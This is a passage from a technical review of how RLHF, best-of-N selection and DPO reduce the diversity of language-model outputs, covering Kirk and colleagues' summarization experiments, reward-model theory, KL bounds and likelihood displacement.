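The reward model still worked well on news articles. It agreed with human preferences on 71.6% of news comparisons, compared with 75.8% of Reddit comparisons, and human raters also agree with one another less often about news summaries. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model wrote worse candidates, and the reward model could choose only among those.

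The advantage of RLHF on news articles also depends on GPT-4's judgment. Kirk and colleagues asked people to check a small sample, with two raters for each of 25 inputs per test set and model:

| Win rate against the reference | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, news | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Human raters | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model on news, but the human raters judged the two models equal. Twenty-five articles are too few to be conclusive, and GPT-4 agreed with the raters on roughly 70% of individual comparisons. Still, the human ratings do not independently support the claim that RLHF summarizes news better than SFT.

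### Sixteen summaries of one post

In summarization, LLaMA 7B had much lower per-input EAD and semantic diversity after RLHF than after SFT, while its NLI diversity showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues plotted these scores and gave exact numbers for Meta's OPT models, which they trained in a similar way at five sizes. Each OPT model was trained on roughly half of the Reddit data, selected by post length, sentiment or forum, and the scores below are averages over these three splits.

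| OPT model size | EAD, SFT | EAD, RLHF | Semantic diversity, SFT | Semantic diversity, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

If all sixteen summaries of a post were identical, each n-gram would occur at least sixteen times, so EAD could not be much above 1/16, or about 0.06. The largest OPT model scored 0.07 after RLHF, so it wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, even at temperature 1. LLaMA's EAD also fell sharply after RLHF, but it stayed well above this level.

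The near-copies probably explain why OPT and LLaMA differ on NLI diversity. For the largest OPT model, NLI diversity fell from 0.06 after SFT to −1.54 after RLHF. Repetition lowers the score because identical sentences entail one another. LLaMA's summaries became more alike in wording and topic, but they did not entail one another noticeably more often. The finding that RLHF leaves NLI diversity unchanged therefore applies to LLaMA but not to OPT.

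A model's outputs can narrow in meaning without narrowing in wording. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's semantic diversity fell during post-training while its EAD, a measure of distinct n-grams, stayed stable or rose. A study that measured only distinct n-grams would have missed this loss, though it would have detected the one in Kirk and colleagues' models.

### Summaries of different posts

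Differences in across-input diversity were much smaller. For LLaMA, the SFT model scored slightly higher than the RLHF model on EAD and semantic diversity, and NLI diversity again did not differ meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless call the result "the first rigorous empirical demonstration of across-input mode collapse" from RLHF, meaning that a model keeps to one style or kind of text whatever the prompt.

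The OPT scores give this claim only partial support:

| Across-input semantic diversity | SFT | RLHF | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 350 million | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

RLHF summaries of different posts varied less than SFT summaries at four model sizes, but just as much at the largest, 6.7 billion parameters. At that size, however, per-input diversity almost vanished, and the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post. A user who wanted one summary of each post would hardly notice, but a user who asked for ten alternative summaries of one post would get roughly the same text ten times.

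### What best-of-16 was meant to separate

Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF but leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Kirk and colleagues included it to test whether the reward model's preferences alone narrow outputs or whether the reinforcement learning optimization is responsible.

For LLaMA, best-of-16 had across-input EAD and semantic diversity similar to or higher than SFT. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the lower across-input diversity of RLHF. Best-of-16 also had the highest win rates in summarization, on both Reddit posts and news articles, so better summaries did not require less across-input diversity in this task.

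This evidence concerns only the smaller of the two effects, because the main diversity results include best-of-16 across inputs but not per input, where RLHF caused the large drop. A per-input score would have required 256 candidate summaries for each post, sixteen for each of the sixteen selected summaries. Without that score, it is unclear from the study how much of the per-input loss the reward model alone would have caused. Best-of-16 also optimizes the reward much less strongly than PPO can, so a difference between the two methods could come from the strength of the optimization rather than its type.

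The OPT reward models with 125 million and 350 million parameters identified the summary that people preferred 48% and 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet RLHF reduced EAD at these sizes from about 0.8 to 0.15, much as it did at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Severe narrowing therefore did not require a reward model that had learned what human raters like. The reward model may still contribute to the narrowing, because even an inaccurate one scores some summaries above others, and PPO can concentrate on those with high scores.

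### The instruction-following models

Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on the AlpacaFarm models and found no meaningful differences. They give no scores for these tests and report diversity in detail only for summarization.

Citations often leave out this null result. This is easy to do because the abstract describes experiments on both tasks and then states that RLHF "significantly reduces output diversity compared to SFT across a variety of measures", without limiting the claim to summarization. For example, *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites the study, among others, for the claim that reinforcement learning with preference objectives "consistently reduces generation diversity".

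Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures missed a real loss of diversity. The measures suit outputs of about a sentence, but answers to instructions are much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than SFT models, and most diversity measures change with length.

Another possibility is that SFT left the AlpacaFarm model with little diversity for RLHF to remove. That model learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, whereas the summarization model learned from summaries by many Reddit users. Klypa and Cherednichenko found that SFT on similar data, the Alpaca dataset, greatly increased the overlap between answers to the same prompt. If this explanation is right, diversity should fall more between the base model and SFT than between SFT and RLHF, whereas if the measures were at fault, a better one should show a gap between SFT and RLHF.

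### Conditions that favoured supervised fine-tuning

The summarization experiment also favoured diversity in the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues trained it for one epoch on text by many human writers, whereas long training and few teachers both tend to narrow SFT models. Their result shows that RLHF can remove much of the diversity that a lightly trained SFT model retains, but not what it removes from a model trained for many epochs on text from one or two teachers.

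Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity, so they could not say how much of it SFT had already removed. Their comparison supports a claim about RLHF relative to SFT, but not about which stage narrows the model's outputs more.

Kirk and colleagues also froze the first 80% of the layers in every summarization model, as well as the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. Freezing lowered performance slightly in the three smallest OPT sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, the reward model's accuracy was 53.8% with frozen layers and 55.9% without. They did not test how freezing affects diversity. It may have kept the SFT model closer to the base model and so preserved more of the base model's variety, but it also limited how much PPO could change the model.

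The main results come from one PPO configuration, for which Kirk and colleagues selected the learning rate by reward and not by diversity. This may have made the loss of diversity look larger, because optimising more strongly for reward may also narrow outputs more. In a separate experiment with other KL coefficients, a larger penalty lowered diversity instead of restoring it.

Kirk and colleagues did not have people rate the diversity of the outputs. Earlier work had shown that the three diversity measures track human judgments on short texts, so this matters less for summaries than for long answers. In the slides for their conference talk, Kirk and colleagues answer the question of RLHF or SFT with "It depends!", and they call it unclear whether the trade-off between generalization and diversity is fundamental or a weakness of current methods.

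### A later test with Llama 3.1

Kirk and colleagues did not release their sampled summaries, so others could not check the diversity scores directly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the closest later test in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on the same collection of news articles, again sampling sixteen summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs.

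Their first result closely matches the one for LLaMA 7B. After SFT on Reddit posts, the model had an EAD of 0.86 and a semantic diversity of 0.46 on news articles. After PPO, these scores fell to 0.63 and 0.21. NLI diversity barely changed, from 1.08 to 1.07.

The generalization result matches only in part. PPO raised the win rate on news articles from 36% to 60% but lowered it on Reddit posts from 60% to 44%, close to the base model's 45%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable PPO training that made the model forget what it had learned in SFT. The better comparison may be GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Its win rate was 63% on Reddit posts and 59% on news, better than SFT on both, as RLHF was in Kirk and colleagues' study. Its semantic diversity was 0.35,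 lower than SFT's but much higher than PPO's.

Karouzos and colleagues also varied the SFT data, which Kirk and colleagues had kept fixed. The effect of reinforcement learning changed with it:

| SFT data | Semantic diversity after SFT | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| News summaries | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
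| News summaries by a larger Llama model | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

PPO halved diversity in the first row of the table, made no difference in the third, and tripled it in the last. Scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 for the SFT models but only from 0.21 to 0.31 for the PPO models. The lowest score came from an SFT model that had imitated a single teacher. Whether PPO appears to narrow outputs therefore depends heavily on how diverse the SFT checkpoint is.

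The first row may also overstate how much useful diversity PPO removed. Its SFT model was fine-tuned without any news summaries and won only 36% of comparisons on news, against 55% to 57% for models whose SFT data included human-written news summaries. Some of its variety probably came from poor summaries, and removing those would be an improvement.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning kept more diversity than the other methods in the last row because the model trains on its own samples and the KL penalty holds it near the reference model. The KL penalty is a doubtful explanation because, if the reference model was the SFT checkpoint, as is usual, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards a semantic diversity of 0.07. The reward model's training data also changed between the third and last rows, so the SFT data may not account for the whole difference. The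 study has no diversity score for the base model.

### Diversity among good answers

Other researchers dispute whether diversity should be measured across all answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts only variety among answers that are good enough. By this measure, post-trained models scored higher than base models on programming and language tasks, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored substantially higher than SFT models.

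This is compatible with a fall in ordinary per-input diversity. Suppose an SFT model gives sixteen answers, of which six are acceptable and all six differ. An RLHF model gives fourteen acceptable answers, but only eight are distinct (again invented figures). The RLHF model repeats its good answers more but still has more distinct ones. In the paper's own results, preference-tuned models likewise generally had more duplicates among their high-quality outputs, but the larger number of such outputs more than made up for it. Whether RLHF makes a model less useful for generating alternatives therefore depends on how many of the SFT model's varied answers were acceptable. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity and win rates separately, so this can't be determined from their scores.

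### Adding the base model

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, included the base model that Kirk and colleagues left out. They sampled ten answers per prompt from four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and scored them with a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their score is

$$D = C \times a_n$$

Here $a_n$ measures how unpredictable the last answer is to the scoring model given the others, in bits per byte. If the answers are repetitive, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict, so $a_n$ is low. The factor $C$ is lower when the answers are implausible to the scoring model, so that random text does not count as diverse.

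| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RL with checkable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop on AlpacaEval and nearly two thirds on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite varied answers. The drop at SFT is statistically clear on both sets. The drop at DPO on AlpacaEval is less certain, because Khoriaty and colleagues call it significant in their text but list a p-value of 1.0.

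The comparison has weaknesses. Khoriaty and colleagues cut every checkpoint's answers to a common length for each prompt and dropped the 111 of the 300 prompts for which that length was too short. The base model also received the prompts without a chat template, so some of its variety may have come from text that did not answer the question. Finally, the comparison does not test the stage that Kirk and colleagues blamed, because OLMo 2's lineage has no PPO stage with a learned reward model.

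## What the reward model contributes

The reward model can narrow outputs only through a procedure that uses its scores. The scores determine which answers that procedure makes more common, so if the reward model ranks one of several good answers above the rest, the others will become less common.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

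$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A difference of 1.10 corresponds to 75% of raters preferring the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2.20 to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

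The Bradley–Terry model allows a reward model to give equally good answers the same score, because an even split among raters implies a difference of zero. In practice, small samples of raters create differences. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) notes that preference datasets typically have only a few labels per item, for example three. Three raters who must each choose one of two equally good answers can't split evenly, and even a two-to-one split implies a score difference of 0.69. Labels on many similar pairs should partly cancel out, but whatever remains becomes a difference in score.

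Human raters often disagree, and Kirk and colleagues cite agreement of about 70% on the Reddit summaries. They also found that reward-model training for the OPT models varied noticeably with the random seed, whereas SFT and RLHF training varied little. Part of a reward model's ranking therefore depends on chance during training.

A reward model can also learn to use surface features. If raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, length helps predict their choices, and the reward model may score a long answer above an equally good short one. The same could happen with formatting or typical phrasing that raters prefer. This would be consistent with RLHF models giving longer answers, although Kirk and colleagues do not trace the length to the reward model's scores.

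### One scale for raters who disagree

Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, and a single score has to combine those tastes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer B nine times out of ten. Overall, raters choose A 58% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.32 in favour of A. This describes neither group, since scores fitted to each group separately would differ by 2.20, in favour of A for the first group and B for the second. If the groups were the same size, A and B would have equal combined scores, and training on those scores would favour neither answer.

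Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a formal argument. They divide raters into groups, where group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the population and has its own preference probabilities $p_u$. They show that the reward-model loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the reward model that fits this average and $\phi^*_u$ those of a model that fits group $u$ alone. Then

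$$\|\phi^*-\phi^*_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and $D$ limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score. The mismatch must be larger for groups with unusual preferences and for groups that make up a smaller share of raters. A second theorem shows that a language model trained on the single reward falls short of the best model for group $u$ by at least an amount that also grows with $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because more data of the same kind cannot remove the gap.

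They tested the argument with two groups of simulated users, whose preferences GPT-4 supplied. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' comparisons and measured how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy on a test set with the same mixture as the training set.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, training mixture |
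|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When majority users outnumbered minority users 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. A developer who tested it on the same mixture of users would not notice this, because overall accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

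Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning several reward models by alternately assigning each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices and refitting each model on its assigned users. Their method, MaxMin, then uses PPO to raise the reward of whichever group the language model currently serves worst. They applied it to Tulu2-7B, an open instruction-following model, and compared it with PPO on a single reward model trained on majority and minority preferences at a ratio of 10:1. GPT-4 judged the resulting models against the original Tulu2-7B. Across three pairs of groups, the single-reward models won 45% to 46% of comparisons when judged by the minority's preferences, and the MaxMin models won 56% to 60%. The test used only 50 prompts, but the MaxMin models did better in all three pairs.

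These results concern whose preferences a model satisfies, and a model can satisfy several groups while giving everyone the same answer. In an earlier experiment in the paper, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. PPO on a single reward made GPT-2, a small older language model, write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The MaxMin version wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which served both groups better. But a model that always writes short, positive reviews may have no more output diversity than one that always writes long, positive ones. Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure output diversity, so their theorem does not show that a single reward model narrows outputs.

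### Scores for answers of similar quality

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly how reward models handle several good answers to the same prompt. They collected open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as for a metaphor or a slogan. For 50 prompts with 15 answers each, 25 people rated each answer from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. They also collected 12,500 judgments on pairs of answers, with 25 people judging each pair. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were split almost evenly among the options.

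They then compared each answer's average human rating with its scores from six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. To isolate answers of similar quality, they removed those with unusually high or low ratings, using stricter and looser cut-offs. The correlation between reward-model scores and human ratings dropped significantly for the remaining answers. It also dropped for the answers on which raters disagreed most. Other ways of choosing the subsets gave the same result.

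Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models give diverging scores to equally good answers, and argue that training then overvalues one of them. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a correlation falls when the range of one variable shrinks. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies only half as much, the correlation for the same reward model is 0.45.

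In the same example, error accounts for half the variance in scores across all answers but 80% among the similar ones, so an optimizer choosing between similar answers is mostly following the reward model's errors. This could still narrow outputs, depending on the kind of error. Errors that consistently favour one style would concentrate outputs on that style, whereas errors that are unrelated from prompt to prompt would reduce variety among answers to the same prompt but have less effect across prompts. Jiang and colleagues did not separate these cases or train a language model on any of the six reward models.

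The title of their paper refers to a different finding, that many language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They do not attribute this similarity to reward models, and they leave open whether pretraining data, alignment, memorization or contamination is responsible. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding, arguing that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt. Their critique covers three claims about homogeneity and its remedies, but not the reward-model results.

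### How far best-of-16 can move a model

In the best-of-16 comparison by Kirk and colleagues, selecting summaries by reward model score preserved across-input diversity. How much we can infer about the reward model from this depends on how far best-of-16 can shift a model's distribution.

The shift can be calculated exactly if no two answers have the same score and each answer is individually improbable. Rank all the SFT model's possible answers by score, and let $u$ be the share of its samples that score below a given answer. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples, $u$ has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence from the selected answers to the original ones is therefore

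$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$ the formula gives 1.84 nats. Many papers state the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, where the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is. They also show that the formula's error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. For $N=16$, the formula is therefore accurate to within 0.05 nats if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 10,000.

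A ceiling on the divergence also limits how strongly best-of-N can favour one kind of answer. Suppose the reward model scores all summaries of one kind, such as those that open with the writer's age, above all others. The table gives the share of selected summaries that would be of that kind.

| N | Ceiling on KL (nats) | Share if 10% of SFT summaries are of this kind | Share if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
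| 4 | 0.64 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 100% | 99.99% or more |

If the reward model always prefers a kind of summary that makes up 1% of the SFT model's outputs, best-of-16 would produce that kind 15% of the time. PPO could produce it every time, at a divergence from the SFT model of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The two methods could therefore differ greatly in diversity with the same reward model, only because PPO had moved further.

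The difference is even greater for near-copies, the form the loss took in the OPT models. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as probable. Suppose the SFT model gives a particular 30-token summary an average probability of one half per token. It would write that summary about once in a billion attempts, and best-of-16 would write it at most 16 times in a billion. A PPO model that always wrote it would have a divergence of about 21 nats from the SFT model. The SFT models' summaries of one post differed widely in wording, so any one summary was probably rare. Best-of-16 could therefore hardly have reproduced the OPT models' near-identical summaries, whatever the reward model's scores.

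How far PPO moved LLaMA 7B is less certain. Kirk and colleagues plot the KL divergence during training on an axis from 0 to 15, but they do not give a unit or say whether the value is for a whole summary or an average per token, so the plot does not provide an exact figure for the comparison. If the scale is in nats per summary, it suggests a shift well beyond 1.84. If it is per token, the shift for a whole summary would be larger still.

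Kirk and colleagues drew the best-of-16 candidates at temperature 0.7, so the 1.84 nats describe the shift from the SFT model at that temperature. The shift from the same model at temperature 1 could be greater. They also used $N=64$ for the main OPT comparisons, which raises the ceiling to 3.17 nats. Even so, best-of-N narrows outputs less than PPO does when the PPO model writes nearly the same summary every time. Their conclusion that the reward model alone cannot explain the across-input drop therefore holds for selection among 16 candidates, but the same scores might still narrow outputs severely under stronger optimization. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates per answer to match a shift of 10 nats.

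### Changing the reward and keeping the optimizer

A direct test would train the same SFT checkpoint on different reward models, with the same optimizer and KL budget, and measure the diversity of each result. *MaxMin-RLHF* comes close to this design, since it uses PPO throughout and varies the reward, but it reports only win rates. The domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity, but where it changed the reward model's training data, it also changed the SFT data.

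The OPT models offer some indirect evidence, because PPO narrowed their outputs severely even where the reward model was no better than guessing. Best-of-N, by contrast, improved on SFT only in models with more than 350 million parameters. PPO could therefore still act on differences between scores from a reward model too poor to select better summaries. The comparison is not controlled, since the language model grew along with the reward model.

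Averaging the scores of several reward models would help to identify which differences are responsible for the lost diversity. If a developer did this with five models trained on the same comparisons using different random seeds, their accidental differences would shrink by a factor of about 2.2, provided the errors were independent. Differences that all five share, such as a preference for longer answers or for the majority's taste, would remain. If the averaged reward restored much of the lost diversity at the same KL divergence, accidents of training would be the likelier cause. If it restored little, the likelier cause would be the raters' shared preferences or the optimizer.

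### When a small difference in score becomes a large loss

Procedures differ greatly in how they treat small score differences. Suppose 25 raters split 13 to 12 between two answers that the SFT model gives equally often. The Bradley–Terry score difference is then 0.08.

| Procedure | Share of the higher-scored answer |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the SFT model | 50% |
| Best possible model under a KL penalty with β = 1 | 52% |
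| Best-of-16 | 99.998% |
| Best possible model with no KL penalty | 100% |

The second row follows from a known solution, given by Beirami and colleagues, in which the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With β = 1 this model reproduces the raters' split, and a smaller β widens the gap between the two answers. Best-of-16 uses only the order of the scores, so a difference of 0.08 has the same effect as a difference of 8. It returns the lower-scored answer only if all sixteen candidates are that answer.

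Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimization when a prompt has many possible answers, each of them improbable, as with summaries. But when a prompt has only a few plausible answers, as in this example, best-of-16 can eliminate all but one while diverging from the original distribution by less than 1 nat. The reward model's arbitrary ranking of equally good answers could then cause a nearly complete loss of diversity without PPO. If the two answers had exactly equal scores and the procedure broke ties at random, both would keep their 50% share under the first three procedures. These procedures therefore narrow the choice among equally good answers only if the reward model scores them differently.

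For longer answers, the evidence suggests that only strong optimization can collapse varied outputs onto near-copies, because the best-of-N calculation shows that light selection cannot do so, whatever scores the reward model gives. It is much less clear how much each stage contributed to the smaller loss of diversity in LLaMA 7B, because per-input diversity for best-of-16 is missing.

A developer could make the missing comparison by saving the early PPO checkpoint that reaches the same KL divergence as best-of-16, sampling both at the same temperature, and measuring per-input diversity. Similar scores would suggest that the reward model and the size of the shift explain the loss of diversity. A lower score for PPO would mean that its way of optimizing removes more diversity than those two factors explain.

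## Direct preference optimization

In RLHF, the reward model is separate from the algorithm that optimizes its scores, so a developer can in principle change one and keep the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for RLHF and found that it matched or beat PPO on the quality of summaries and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution in theory, so they should narrow outputs equally, but their effects on diversity differ in practice. DPO alone can remove half of a model's semantic diversity or none of it.

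### From a rater's choice to a loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from RLHF's own objective. They start from the solution that appeared earlier for the best possible model under a reward $r$ and a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

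where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse and gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi$, gives the earlier DPO loss in a more compact form:

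$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable than under the reference model and negative for answers it has made less probable. DPO needs no reinforcement learning because the model that defines the implicit reward is already the best model for that reward.

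Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model now gives the preferred answer twice its reference probability and the rejected answer half. The implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, which correspond to a 53% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Each update is proportional to one minus this chance, so the pair's updates are still nearly as large as at the start. The chance reaches 95% only when the two log-ratios differ by about 29 nats. With a small $\beta$, DPO therefore keeps changing a pair's probabilities until they are far from their reference values.

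DPO and RLHF would produce the same distribution if they had the same raters, reference model and $\beta$, unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to represent the solution. Rafailov and colleagues describe the KL penalty in this solution as a way to maintain diversity and prevent collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes lost diversity to the same penalty, because its direction favours a few of the reference model's likely answers over covering all of them. Both claims can be true, since a KL penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, and a penalty in the other direction might preserve more still. Both methods share the penalty, so it can't explain a difference between them.

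### What the loss leaves open

In practice, RLHF and DPO fall short of the ideal in different ways. In RLHF, the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. DPO uses pairs of answers fixed before training starts, often written by other models. If an answer outside the dataset becomes common during DPO, the loss has no term for it.

A typical pair also has only one label. The loss for a single label keeps falling as the preferred answer's advantage grows, so it has no minimum at any finite ratio. Only limited training, or other pairs that pull in a different direction, stops the ratio from growing.

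The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, relative to the reference model, and not on their total. In the invented example below, a prompt has six possible answers, and DPO raises the ratio of preferred to rejected from 1 to 10. The last three rows have the same loss.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Four other answers | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
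| Before DPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 each | 5.2 |
| Preferred answer gains | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.10 each | 4.1 |
| One other answer gains | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.59 for one, 0.10 for the rest | 3.6 |
| All four others gain | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.22 each | 5.0 |

During DPO, the preferred answer can become less probable even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To produce it in a very simple setting, they taught three models, with one to eight billion parameters, to reply in a single token whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, while other spellings of "Yes" became more probable. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the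 probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the preferred and rejected answers. A language model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. If the vectors are similar, these movements largely cancel, including the part that represents a shared meaning such as refusal. The tokens that gain probability are those whose vectors match the remaining movement, and they can mean the opposite of the preferred token.

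The same thing happens with longer answers. Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two answers in each UltraFeedback pair were, then trained on subsets of 512 pairs. The preferred answers lost the most probability in the subsets with the most similar pairs and gained probability in those with the least similar. When they ran DPO to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers in the pair had been refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

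Razin and colleagues tracked probabilities and refusals, neither of which measures how varied the outputs became. As the table illustrates, displacement can narrow a model's outputs if one answer gains the lost probability, but it can leave their diversity almost intact if many answers share it. DPO's effect on diversity is therefore harder to predict than the shared optimum suggests.

Preference pairs also don't show how to divide probability among several good answers. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* for agents that can complete a task by several routes. Pairs of one success and one failure separate good routes from bad ones, but they set no target for the balance among the good routes, so most of the probability can end up on one.

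### Why the starting point should matter

The shared optimum suggests why DPO might remove much more diversity from one model than from another, though this is an interpretation that no experiment has isolated. The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by factors that depend on the reward. A preference for one kind of answer can therefore narrow the outputs a lot if the reference model spreads its probability widely, but only a little if SFT has already put nearly all the probability on one kind of answer.

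Suppose a model can approach a problem in four ways, raters prefer one of them to each of the others nine times out of ten, and $\beta$ is 1. The DPO optimum then multiplies the odds of the preferred approach by nine.

| Starting model | Approach that raters prefer | Effective approaches before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely approaches | Any one of them | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| One approach at 91%, three at 3% each | The common one | 1.5 | 1.1 |
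| One approach at 91%, three at 3% each | One of the rare ones | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Training on the same preferences reduces the effective number of approaches by 1.7 in the evenly spread model and by at most 0.4 in the narrow one. It can only reduce the evenly spread model's diversity, but it can increase the narrow model's by making an approach that SFT had almost eliminated more likely.

This would explain why, in the Olmo 3 models, DPO removed 23% of the base model's semantic diversity in the Instruct lineage but only 4% in the Think lineage, which had already lost more during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues give the same explanation, that SFT had left DPO little to remove. However, the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, and likelihood displacement, among other things, may prevent that.

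### Stories by two OLMo models

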